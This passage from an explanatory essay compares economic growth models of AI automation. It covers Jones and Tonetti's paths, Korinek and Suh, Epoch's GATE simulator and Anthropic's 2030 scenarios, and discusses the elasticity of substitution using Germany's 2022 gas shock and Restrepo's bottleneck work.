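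Yet the forecasts for the next few decades barely changed. Income per person in 2060 is a little over twice its 2020 level in both versions, although it eventually goes to infinity in only one of them. Whether Φ is 0.9 or 1.3 greatly changes the forecast for 2300 but makes little difference within the lifetime of anyone now alive. The speed at which machines improve matters far more for the coming decades, and the two paths differ in that speed.

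The table is only a guide, since a different σ would also change the estimates of how fast people and machines improved in the past. But the middle column doesn't depend on how hard new ideas are to find. If ideas had been easier to find than φ = −2 implies, there would have been more of them, but each must have done less for productivity, because we know how much growth there was. These two corrections cancel out, so Ekerdt and Wu's more optimistic estimate of λ/(1−φ), for example, wouldn't change Φ, which would rise only if something changed from the past.

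### Can a model of the past represent AI?

Coey doubts that it can. On 11 March 2026, Coey wrote of the January version that there is "nothing particularly 'AI' about the model", since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years earlier. Two of Coey's five objections concern the idea production function.

One is that λ and φ may change with the arrival of AI. AI could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, or choose better directions to explore, which would raise λ. Such changes don't cancel out. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ on the slow path would rise from 0.95 to about 1.43. Even then, starting from 2% growth, the one-equation formula puts the explosion more than a century away. The argument that AI would raise λ is weaker, because Jones and Tonetti already set λ to 1, and a higher value would mean that doubling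 research more than doubles discoveries.

Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, which treats a better training method for AI the same as a better plough. The model therefore has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI. A model with several stocks of ideas, each affecting output differently, could include one. In the present model, research can speed up only as fast as the whole economy can pay for it.

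Coey's other three objections, about digital workers, machines that assist people, and inventors who aim at bottlenecks, concern the weak links themselves. In this model, digital workers would differ from machines only if they were better at the tasks that are hard for machines. That would lower the slope µ, and a drop from 3.93 to 3.46 would be enough to raise Φ above 1.

The March version introduced the fast path eighteen days after Coey's post. This path only partly answers the complaint that the model merely extends the past. Machines improve faster, but λ, φ and the single stock of ideas are unchanged, and the faster rate is itself historical, taken from one industry between 1987 and 2017.

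The January version simulated something closer to what AI optimists have in mind, a one-time 25% rise in research productivity on top of the historical trend. Income in 2040 was 22% above trend instead of 4%, and growth over those twenty years was about one percentage point higher. Jones and Tonetti call the 25% somewhat arbitrary and say it could be too large or too small, but it is small compared with the claims made for AI scientists. The model's equations imply that doubling research productivity would add roughly three to four percentage points to growth within a few years, so growth in the model could accelerate quickly even without the fast path if AI makes research much more productive.

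The fast path also starts in 2020, and the economy has not followed it. On that path, income per person would have been growing by more than 5% a year by 2025, and total output by about 6%. Output in US private nonfarm business actually grew by 2.6% that year. By the end of 2026, income on the path would already be about a sixth above trend. The path is still useful as a thought experiment about machines that improve this quickly, but its dates are too early. To join it today, an economy would first have to double its growth rate. Even if that happened overnight, income would become infinite in the mid-2060s at the earliest. The initial rate of 4.7% in the May slides is already near the top of the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest.

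Jones and Tonetti acknowledge most of these limits. They describe the simulations as "inherently speculative", though grounded in measurement, and say the share of tasks people keep forever is illustrative rather than an estimate. They regard the two paths as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of both.

Growth could be faster than the fast path or slower than the slow one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from assumed paths of AI capability instead of past automation, and in its extreme scenario growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, about twice the fast path's rate for that year. If the language model's history of automation is off by a factor of two, Φ on historical trends is about 0.57, and growth eventually settles at 1.3% a year, below the rate the United States has kept up since 1870.

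## Simulations that start from other assumptions

Jones and Tonetti infer from past data how fast machines improve. Other economists have instead made assumptions about how much computing power each task needs or how quickly firms will adopt AI. Three such models give growth rates from about 2% to 18% a year. Most of that range comes from how fast machines take over tasks, and much of the rest from how much the economy invests in response.

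### Tasks ranked by complexity

The earliest and simplest of the three simulations is in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to perform them. In line with Moravec's paradox, adding up a spreadsheet takes far less computation than walking over uneven ground. They assume that the complexity machines can handle grows exponentially, much as computing power has. The pace of automation then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

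If there is always a tail of more complex tasks, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining work each year without ever finishing. If the human brain's finite computing power sets an upper limit on complexity, machines eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all with σ at 0.5:

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year forever | Growth stays at about 2% a year |
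| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Growth rises to 18% a year, and wages collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner, and wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 20 and 5 years come from Geoffrey Hinton's estimate in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Both periods begin at the start of the simulation, not on a calendar date.

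The 18% depends on saving behaviour rather than on anything about AI. Once machines do every task, output is proportional to the capital stock, and each unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year. Long-run growth is then:

(0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 18%

The 0.10 is the share of machines that wear out each year, the 0.04 measures households' impatience, and the 2 measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. σ does not appear because no human task is left to act as a bottleneck.

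To grow this fast, the economy has to invest 56% of its output. If it invested only 20%, as in the Jones and Tonetti model, new machines would add 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, to the capital stock each year. That would replace the 10% that wore out, so growth would be zero. Even if only 5% wore out each year, growth would be 5%. In this model, where technology otherwise stands still, full automation makes very fast growth possible, but only if people give up a lot of consumption.

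Weak links also stop holding back output before automation is complete. In this model, machines do an automated task exactly as well as people, and their only advantage is that the economy can build more of them. When few enough tasks still require people, there are more than enough people to do them. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, this happens once machines can do a share K/(K+L) of all tasks. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 82% whatever the value of σ. Beyond the threshold, wages fall to what a machine earns, and only more machines can raise output.

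Building more machines also raises the threshold, which is why wages recover in the fourth scenario. By about year 9, capital is so plentiful that people are scarce again. In the Jones and Tonetti model, by contrast, machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do, so the remaining human tasks become relatively scarcer. The history of computing fits that assumption better, so Korinek and Suh probably understate how long the last human tasks could hold output back.

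Their model does show that double-digit growth is possible without full automation. As long as investment keeps up, long-run growth equals the automation rate (the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year) divided by 1−σ. In the business-as-usual scenario, that is 1%/0.5, or 2%. An automation rate of 5% would produce 10% growth, and a rate of 9% would produce 18%. Automating faster than that would not raise growth further, because the economy could not build machines quickly enough to keep up.

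All four scenarios hold technology fixed apart from automation. In one extension, machines also do research, and income becomes infinite at a finite date if they do enough of it. Aghion and colleagues found the same condition for σ = 1. If research and production are equally automated, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks, based on the US estimates for research. In Korinek and Suh's numerical illustration, the explosion comes shortly after year 10. A second extension adds a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Growth then eventually stops because nothing makes the resource more productive. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter in reality but do not combine them in one model.

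### Computing power that the economy has to pay for

Korinek and Suh assume that computing power keeps growing, whereas *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) makes that growth depend on investment. GATE is a simulator from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Users choose their own assumptions and see the resulting path of the world economy.

The simulated economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. This spending determines its "effective compute", which is its computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Some of this compute trains larger AI models, which can do more kinds of tasks. The rest runs copies of these models, which Epoch AI calls digital workers. The number of digital workers on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to produce one worker's output. Digital workers raise the economy's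 output, and the extra output pays for more chips and research.

In this simulation, AI automates hardly any new tasks until training compute reaches a threshold. Above it, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of additional tasks, until none are left. For example, if full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the remaining tasks as counted at the threshold. A smaller gap between the threshold and full automation makes automation more abrupt. Users choose this gap and the amount of compute that full automation requires. The date of full automation depends on these choices and on investment.

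*GATE* has weaker bottlenecks than the other models. Its default σ is about 0.61, near the middle of a range of estimates for whole economies. This σ applies only to substitution between human labour tasks. Ordinary capital, such as buildings and conventional machinery, can replace labour more easily, with an elasticity of 1. If AI made half of all human work infinitely productive, while the displaced workers stayed idle and the stock of ordinary capital stayed the same, output would double under GATE's default settings. In the Jones and Tonetti example, with σ at 0.3, the same improvement added 19%.

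Users can set σ anywhere between 0.17 and 0.83. The same improvement would raise output by only 9% at the low end and multiply it by more than nine at the high end. The default also lets displaced workers move to the remaining tasks at once. In this example, that alone would make output triple instead of double. Epoch AI acknowledges that letting workers move freely could make AI's effects look too fast.

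In the simulator, research improves only chips and algorithms. The feedback is strong for hardware. If research spending grows 1% a year faster, chip efficiency eventually grows about 1.8% a year faster, compared with about 0.33% for ideas in the US economy as a whole. The default settings cap chip efficiency at 100,000 times its starting level. All other technology stays constant, so AI can't discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Epoch AI left out these other advances partly because they could make future consumption infinite, which would prevent the simulator from comparing investment plans. The omission may make the results too cautious, because growth in a model without these advances levels off at a high rate after full automation instead of exploding.

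The model assumes that investment follows the plan that would benefit households most in the long run. This is generous, because real companies capture only part of the value of their research and don't know whether AI progress will stall. Two optional settings reduce investment to account for these problems. The model also assumes that building quickly wastes money. If the economy spent as much on new machines in one year as all its existing machines were worth, the model's equation implies that about 27% of the spending would be lost.

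A more serious weakness is that GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike. More computing power can provide more AI programmers, but an AI bricklayer also needs a robot body. The model also leaves out possible shortages of training data, which matter most for physical tasks, where data are expensive to collect. The assumption that more compute will eventually automate every task is therefore much more plausible for office work than for construction.

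### Scenarios for cognitive work up to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, whose work for Anthropic appeared in September 2026, avoid the question of physical work by leaving it out. They consider only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers, and stop at the start of 2030. They set σ at 0.5 and assume a path for AI instead of deriving one from computing power:

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
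|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with a future without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. In that scenario, AI can affect half of all human tasks and does 60% of that work, or 30% of all human tasks. This raises total factor productivity by 13%. Most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, which offsets part of the gain.

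The high growth rate comes from the speed of the change. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 imply that AI then did about 1.4% of human tasks. In the extreme scenario, their adoption curves raise this share from about 17% to 30% during 2029. Since nine tenths of that use replaces workers, roughly 14% of the tasks still done by people pass to machines in that year. That is about eight times the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for US private business since 1950. In the substantial scenario the rate is about 4%, before counting any new tasks created for people, which is close to Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the computer industry. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek says that even an AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

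New ideas contribute almost nothing to growth in the model. AI makes the economy richer, which increases research budgets, but even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. The model also has no loop from new ideas to further automation, so Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of the contribution from new ideas as probably too low. Any acceleration from AI improving itself has to be included in the assumed productivity gains. The 15% growth rate therefore comes from very rapid adoption rather than a feedback loop in the model.

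Much also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. They admit that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital, but argue that investors around the world can finance and build computing power within a year or two. If the response were only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher instead of 32%. With unlimited capital at a constant price, it would be 43% higher.

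Growth of 15% in 2029 would not necessarily last. The adoption curves are S-shaped, so AI eventually takes on fewer additional tasks each year. If the extreme curves are extended beyond 2030, AI takes on about another 12% of human tasks in 2030 and 9% in 2031. Physical work would also become a more serious bottleneck. Cognitive work accounts for about 37% of all costs in this model. By the infinite-productivity formula, perfecting all of it would raise output by 60% if nothing else changed, which is less than four years of growth at 15%. Moving displaced workers into other tasks and adding new machines would raise this limit, but sustaining 15% growth would still require robots or much faster progress in other technology.

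Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They did survey US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they ran the answers through the model, the median respondent's implied growth rate was 5.3%, and the middle half ranged from 3% to 10%. This is evidence about public expectations, not about AI, but it shows how much room for disagreement there is even within one model. Readers can also enter their own assumptions in the online tool that accompanies the research, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

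### What explains the spread

The table sets these models beside the two Jones and Tonetti paths, with figures from the version of 29 March 2026.

| Model and scenario | When machines do every task | σ | Feedback through ideas | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, slow path | Never | 0.3 | Yes | 2.0–2.2% | 2.0–2.2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast path | Never, but income becomes infinite around 2060 | 0.3 | Yes | 6.1% | 9.6% |
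| *GATE* | Eventually; date depends on user's settings | 0.61 by default | Chips and algorithms only | Depends on settings | Depends on settings |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Never | 0.5 | No | About 2%, undated | About 2%, undated |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI | After 20 years | 0.5 | No | 18% in the long run, undated | 18% in the long run, undated |
| Korinek and Suh, aggressive AGI | After 5 years | 0.5 | No | 18% in the long run, undated | 18% in the long run, undated |
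| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Not modelled | 0.5 | Very weak | 2.4% | Not modelled |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Not modelled | 0.5 | Very weak | 5.4% | Not modelled |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Not modelled | 0.5 | Very weak | 15.4% | Not modelled |

Differences in the speed of automation account for most of the spread in projected growth. Korinek and Suh keep σ at 0.5 in every scenario, yet growth ranges from 2% to 18%. The Anthropic scenarios use the same σ and range from 2.4% to 15.4%. Under the rule that growth equals the automation rate divided by 1−σ, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.61 only roughly doubles the growth that a given automation rate produces. The automation rates vary more, from 1% to about 14% a year, and in the two AGI scenarios the remaining human tasks disappear.

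Investment comes second. It determines whether full automation in the Korinek and Suh model brings growth of 18% or none at all, and it changes the GDP gain in the extreme Anthropic scenario by a factor of two. Feedback through ideas matters less over these horizons than the debate about a flywheel might suggest, since the highest growth rates in the table come from models with little or none of it. It matters more later, because growth levels off after full automation without it but keeps rising on the fast Jones and Tonetti path.

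Some of the figures are not directly comparable. Jones and Tonetti report growth in income per person, while the Anthropic figures are for growth in total US GDP and would be about 0.3 percentage points lower per person. GATE covers the whole world. The dates on the fast Jones and Tonetti path are too early.

Even σ means different things in different models. Jones and Tonetti treat a person and a machine as interchangeable within a task, after adjusting for productivity. In the Anthropic model, σ also applies within a task, so a contract reviewed by AI is an imperfect substitute for one reviewed by a lawyer. The same value of σ therefore implies stronger bottlenecks in the Anthropic model. The models are also not independent of one another, because Korinek is an author of two of them and Jones worked on both the Anthropic scenarios and the model with Tonetti. Similar results from these models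 are therefore weaker confirmation than similar results from separate teams would be.

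## How easily one task can make up for another

The models described so far use very different values for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and had reportedly moved to 0.2 by July. The GATE simulator starts from 0.61. Nobody has measured σ directly. The closest evidence is on how easily firms swap labour for capital, and it is compatible with most of this range.

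### Why σ is hard to measure

To measure σ, an economist would need the price and quantity of every task, but few tasks have a price of their own. A hospital pays a radiologist a salary and leases a scanner, and no statistics separate what it spends on reading scans from what it spends on talking to surgeons. Official data do cover wages, hours, and the quantity and cost of machines, so economists can estimate how much more capital per worker firms use when labour becomes more expensive relative to capital.

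Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If σ is 0.3 and no tasks shift between workers and machines, firms end up with about 3% more capital per worker. But the higher wage also makes it worth automating some tasks, which might bring the increase to 5%. An economist who sees only total capital and labour would estimate an elasticity of 0.5. Because automation adds to the response, Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of substitution between capital and labour as an upper bound on σ.

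The bound can be very loose. In the baseline case of their simulation (version of 29 March 2026), the capital share settles at a constant level. The equations then imply that a 10% rise in relative wages eventually raises capital per worker by 10%, an elasticity of 1, even though σ is 0.3. The elasticity would still be 1 if σ were 0.1. If the real economy works like this, estimates below 1 come from firms that are still adjusting, and we can't tell from them how far σ is below the estimate.

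The bound also depends on people and machines being interchangeable within a task. Coey objects that people often work jointly with AI. A haulage firm, for example, can't replace drivers with more trucks while each truck needs a driver. If most work were like this, capital per worker would barely respond to wages, and the measured elasticity could be lower than σ.

### Estimates from capital and labour

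Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates. Gechert and colleagues (2022) pooled 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias (some results get published more easily than others) and for problems with the methods. Oberfield and Raval (2021) started from individual US manufacturing plants, added the effect of production moving between plants that use more capital and plants that use less, and found 0.5 to 0.7. Young (2025) used US industry data to fit an equation with capital, labour and the goods and services firms buy from one another, and found 0.4 to 0.5.

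The March value of 0.3 is the lowest of the three. If 0.3 is an upper bound, σ should be below it, which would justify a move to 0.2. But if the upper bound is 0.7, σ could just as well be 0.5. The falling share of income paid to computers doesn't narrow this range.

A single elasticity estimated from factory data may also be a poor guide to AI, because AI's costs may differ from those of the machines in these studies. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) develop a theory in which automating a task has a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model, as well as a running cost. If fine-tuning costs $100,000, it adds $10 per use for a firm that does the task 10,000 times, but only one cent for a firm that does it ten million times. AI can therefore be cheaper than a worker at a large firm and more expensive at a small one. In this theory, the elasticity between labour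 and AI depends on these costs. They apply the theory to computer vision, using costs they estimated from a fine-tuning experiment.

### More time, more ways to substitute

A car factory that runs out of a particular chip this week can't make up for it with extra tyres. Within months it may find another supplier, and within years it can redesign the car. Substitution gets easier with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a gas-fired glass-melting furnace. Switching it to fuel oil overnight is probably impossible, but a German manufacturer managed it given time.

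Substitution is also easier for a whole economy than for a single firm. Suppose each bakery needs a fixed amount of gas per loaf, but bakeries with better ovens need less. When gas becomes expensive, the less efficient bakeries have to charge more and lose customers to the others. The country then uses less gas per loaf, although no bakery has changed how it bakes. So even if a process can't run without some input, the economy may still be able to substitute away from it. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of 1 even if none of its firms can substitute at all.

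Both points suggest a higher σ for a forecast to 2060 than for one to 2030. But much of how firms adjust over decades is by automating, which the growth models already count separately, so raising σ to include it would count it twice. Only other changes, such as redesigning products or buying different goods, justify a higher σ over longer periods.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 Germany had to find out how well it could replace an important input at short notice. It had been getting 55% of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines, and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. In March, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Moll and several co-authors estimated that losing Russian gas would reduce Germany's output by 1 to 3% in the first year. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that such use of mathematical models was irresponsible.

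Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12%. Moll and colleagues attribute one of the 12% forecasts to the economist Tom Krebs, but the baseline in his *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (2022) was a loss of 3.2 to 8%. The pessimists feared that less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine.

Moll and colleagues use the constant-elasticity formula to explain their optimism. Gas made up only about 1% of German spending. The table shows how much output falls for two sizes of cut. The entries for a 20% cut with σ of 0, 0.05 and 1 are their results, and the others follow from the same formula.

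| σ between gas and everything else | Output lost if gas falls by 20% | Output lost if gas falls by 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

If σ is exactly zero, losing a fifth of the gas makes a fifth of all other inputs useless. Even a little flexibility avoids most of that loss when the cut is moderate, but much less of it when the cut is large.

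Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany from June 2022 and shut its main pipeline at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, the missing Russian gas amounted to 41% of Germany's usual consumption. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced about four fifths of it, although part of the total supply went into storage. Gas consumption fell by 20%, with industry using 26% less and households 17% less. Output of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals fell by close to 20%, but output in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Companies imported many of the gas-intensive products they could no longer make cheaply, which helped stop the losses from spreading to other industries. GDP fell by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated.

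This rules out the most pessimistic forecasts. Output was roughly flat, so a 12% loss would mean Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12%. But we can't tell a 2% loss from a 4% loss, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas. The forecasters are also judging their own forecast. Critics said the extra months of Russian deliveries gave Germany time to fill its storage, but Moll and colleagues calculate that an immediate stop in March would still have left storage about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%.

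Gas rose from about 1% of German spending to about 4% while its use fell by a fifth. With these figures, the formula gives a σ of roughly 0.14, at which a 20% cut in gas reduces output by about 0.5%. The estimate is rough because it combines a peak in spending with an average fall in use, and because not every household paid the market price. Hamilton (2023), in *Discussion of "The Power of Substitution"*, notes that the gas price rose less than expected. Imports were part of the reason. Overall, gas seems to have been hard to replace within a year, but the damage was small because the remaining shortage was moderate and gas was a small part of the economy.

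*The ‘Baqaee-Farhi approach’ and a gas embargo* criticises the method on two grounds. First, the results are very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. For a 30% cut, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.04 raises the loss in the formula from about 2% to 15%. Second, estimates of σ come from ordinary price changes and may not hold in a huge shock, since a constant σ is only an approximation around normal conditions. For example, households can easily turn down the thermostat at first, but they can't keep turning it down all winter.

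This second criticism applies even more strongly to AI. Growth models apply a single σ to changes in relative quantities far larger than any in the data. If people first use cheap AI where it easily replaces other things, σ could fall as AI becomes more plentiful, and the gains would level off sooner. New products could also raise σ.

Germany could also import gas and ammonia from countries with plenty of both. If AI spreads everywhere, importing will help less, because most countries will be short of the same things and some of those things, such as elderly care, are hard to import.

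Moll, who defended the power of substitution in the gas debate, also co-wrote the case against double-digit growth. The two positions are compatible because some flexibility can protect an economy from a shortage without making abundance very valuable. At a σ of 0.14, losing a fifth of the gas reduces output by about 0.5%, while an infinite supply would raise it by only 0.16%. Moll and Imas therefore make continued high spending on automated goods one of their conditions for explosive growth.

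### New products and new ways of working

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. One objection is that this assumption might exaggerate the bottlenecks, because it leaves out ways around them. People invent new products, and firms drop steps that once seemed unavoidable.

Simply adding new tasks to the model would make this worse. Suppose σ is 0.5 and one unit of labour is divided equally between tasks. In the formula without weights, two tasks give an output of 1/(2 + 2), or 0.25, and three give 1/(3 + 3 + 3), or 0.11. Output now depends on the third task too, and that task takes labour away from the others. In many other growth models, a greater variety of goods raises output, but those models assume that the goods can easily replace one another.

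Jones and Tonetti instead treat new work as a new procedure for an old task. Each task can have any number of procedures, some using people and some using machines, and firms choose the cheapest. Inventing a better procedure then has the same effect as raising the productivity of machines or people at that task, which the model already allows.

The reply works well for new ways of meeting an old need. Digital cameras made film development unnecessary, but film and digital photography can both be treated as procedures for the task of recording a picture. That task, however, is much broader than developing film. Almost any innovation fits the model if the tasks are broad enough, but broad tasks may have a different σ from narrow ones, and machines may have taken over a different share of them. The language model's lists include steps as narrow as attaching tyres. The reply is therefore a better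 defence of the model's structure than of the numbers.

Firms also decide where one task ends and the next begins. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain without a person in between. Suppose a person can do the middle one of three steps for $2 and AI can do it for $3, but each handover between a person and AI costs $1. Keeping the person costs $4 with the two handovers, so the firm gives the step to AI even though the person is cheaper for that step alone. Gains from better AI are also non-linear in this model, because a small improvement that joins two chains can remove a person and two handovers at once. This makes sudden gains more plausible than in the Jones and Tonetti model, where firms automate each task separately.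 Chaining doesn't help with steps that AI can't do at all.

### How much the forecast depends on σ

In the cognitive-work example, machines become infinitely productive at tasks worth a third of all costs. The results depend on whether the freed workers and machines stay idle or are spread evenly over the remaining tasks.

| σ | Gain if freed inputs stay idle | Gain if they move to other tasks | Extra growth per year over 20 years if they move |
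|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 57% | 2.3 points |
| 0.2 | 11% | 66% | 2.6 points |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% | 4.1 points |
| 0.7 | 158% | 286% | 7.0 points |

Whether σ is 0.2 or 0.3 matters little once people can change jobs, because most of the gain then comes from the extra labour in the remaining tasks. Above 0.5, the gain rises steeply. On these figures, a σ of 0.7 would more than quadruple the historical growth rate for two decades without any new ideas, though 0.7 is the top of the plausible range based on the capital and labour estimates. Small differences near 0.3 do matter in the very long run, because at the historical rate of automation the feedback strength passes 1 at a σ of about 0.32.

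Better evidence would have to come from individual tasks. AI has recently made some tasks much cheaper, such as translation and routine programming. Researchers could follow firms that buy or do these tasks and record how spending on them changes relative to spending on tasks AI hasn't affected. Suppose a firm spends $100 on each group, and the price of the affected tasks falls tenfold relative to the price of the unaffected ones. For every $100 the firm then spends on unaffected tasks, it would spend $16 on affected ones if σ is 0.2, $20 if it is 0.3, $32 if it is 0.5 and $50 if it is 0.7.

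Such a study could probably distinguish 0.3 from 0.7, but not 0.2 from 0.3. Researchers would have to keep the list of tasks fixed, because otherwise new uses of AI would look like easy substitution, as may have happened with computers. Repeating the study in the same firms after one, five and ten years would show how quickly substitution grows. Researchers would also need to follow whole industries to capture customers who switch to other firms or goods.

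## Whether some essential tasks will stay with people

Jones and Tonetti (version of 29 March 2026) expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several more decades, including calming an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. In their model, long-run growth explodes if machines eventually do all such tasks, but if some stay with people forever, it falls to the rate at which people improve.

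These examples involve different obstacles. Rewiring an old building is hard for a robot because the space behind each wall is different, but the owner doesn't mind who does the work, so better robots could take it over. In sport, a motorcycle can already outrun any sprinter, but few people would pay to watch it win the 100 metres, and better robots wouldn't make them lose interest in human athletes.

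### Human-level machines by 2030

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted in July 2026 that by about 2030 machines would outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth needs. At its historical rate of decline, people's share of tasks would fall only from 19% in 2023 to about 17% in 2030. McCluskey thinks this trend is out of date. He argues that about a decade ago AI moved from systems that learn a single task to systems that apply what they learn from one task to another. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

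He expects physical work to follow the same rapid trend that METR found in software projects. He thinks robot software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more computing power and data, so ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint. Jones also thinks machines could come to do everything people can do at no greater cost, but that this is by no means certain within the next few decades.

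McCluskey adds that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. σ would indeed lose its main role, because a shortage of people would no longer limit output. But output would still depend on how well machines did their worst tasks. If software improved by 30% a year and robot nurses by 3%, Baumol's cost disease would gradually pull productivity growth down towards 3%, even in an economy run entirely by machines.

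His prediction also leaves out tasks that growth doesn't need. He accepts that something may prevent the automation of dementia care or sports, but doubts that either is necessary for "expanding Elon Musk's empire". Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow this exception, because every task in it is essential.

### Work that growth can do without

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. A type of work is a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows indefinitely. He suggests that likely bottlenecks include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed, without its price rising excessively. His suggested examples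 are crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

The constant-elasticity formula cannot represent supplementary work. If one task stays fixed while all the others expand, either output stops growing or the price of that task rises without limit, whatever the value of σ. We therefore cannot use an estimate of σ to determine whether the economy could keep growing without more hotel staff.

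Restrepo makes two assumptions. Computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, including physical work through the machines they control, and the economy's computing power grows without limit. Machines then eventually take on all bottleneck work. If people alone did one essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and at some point the economy would gain more by moving computing power to that task. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

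output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replicate all human work)

A is the output per unit of computing power. People and computers now add to output separately, so a fixed number of people no longer limits output. Output eventually grows as fast as computing power, even without any other technical progress.

But wages stop growing with output. Suppose replicating an hour of a plumber's work takes computing power that could otherwise produce $50 worth of goods. No customer will pay a plumber more than $50 an hour, but a plumber can earn that much because each hour of work frees the computing power to produce those goods instead. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replicate them, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. As computing power grows, labour's share of income falls towards zero. It is 10% when computers can do nine times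 as much work as all people together, and 1% when they can do 99 times as much.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up higher than in an economy without AI. People could always set up a zone without AI and produce as before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least as much in total. He concedes that this argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. In *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that the comparison is with an economy that has no automation at all, so it doesn't show that workers would gain relative to today's partly automated economy.

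When computers also do the research, output grows faster than computing power. With the US estimate of φ = −2, output grows a third faster, so 30% annual growth in computing power would produce 40% growth in output. Restrepo stresses that this is not an explosion, but his result depends on taking the growth of computing power as given. If the economy spent a fixed share of its output on computers, as in several of the earlier models, faster growth would pay for more computers and growth would explode.

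Computing power could also grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips kept improving for longer, and better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. But chips are approaching atomic limits, and algorithms have theoretical limits too.

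### A reply based on physical work

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that physical tasks may take so much computing power that people keep doing them. Bara divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and finds that labour's share of income can settle above zero.

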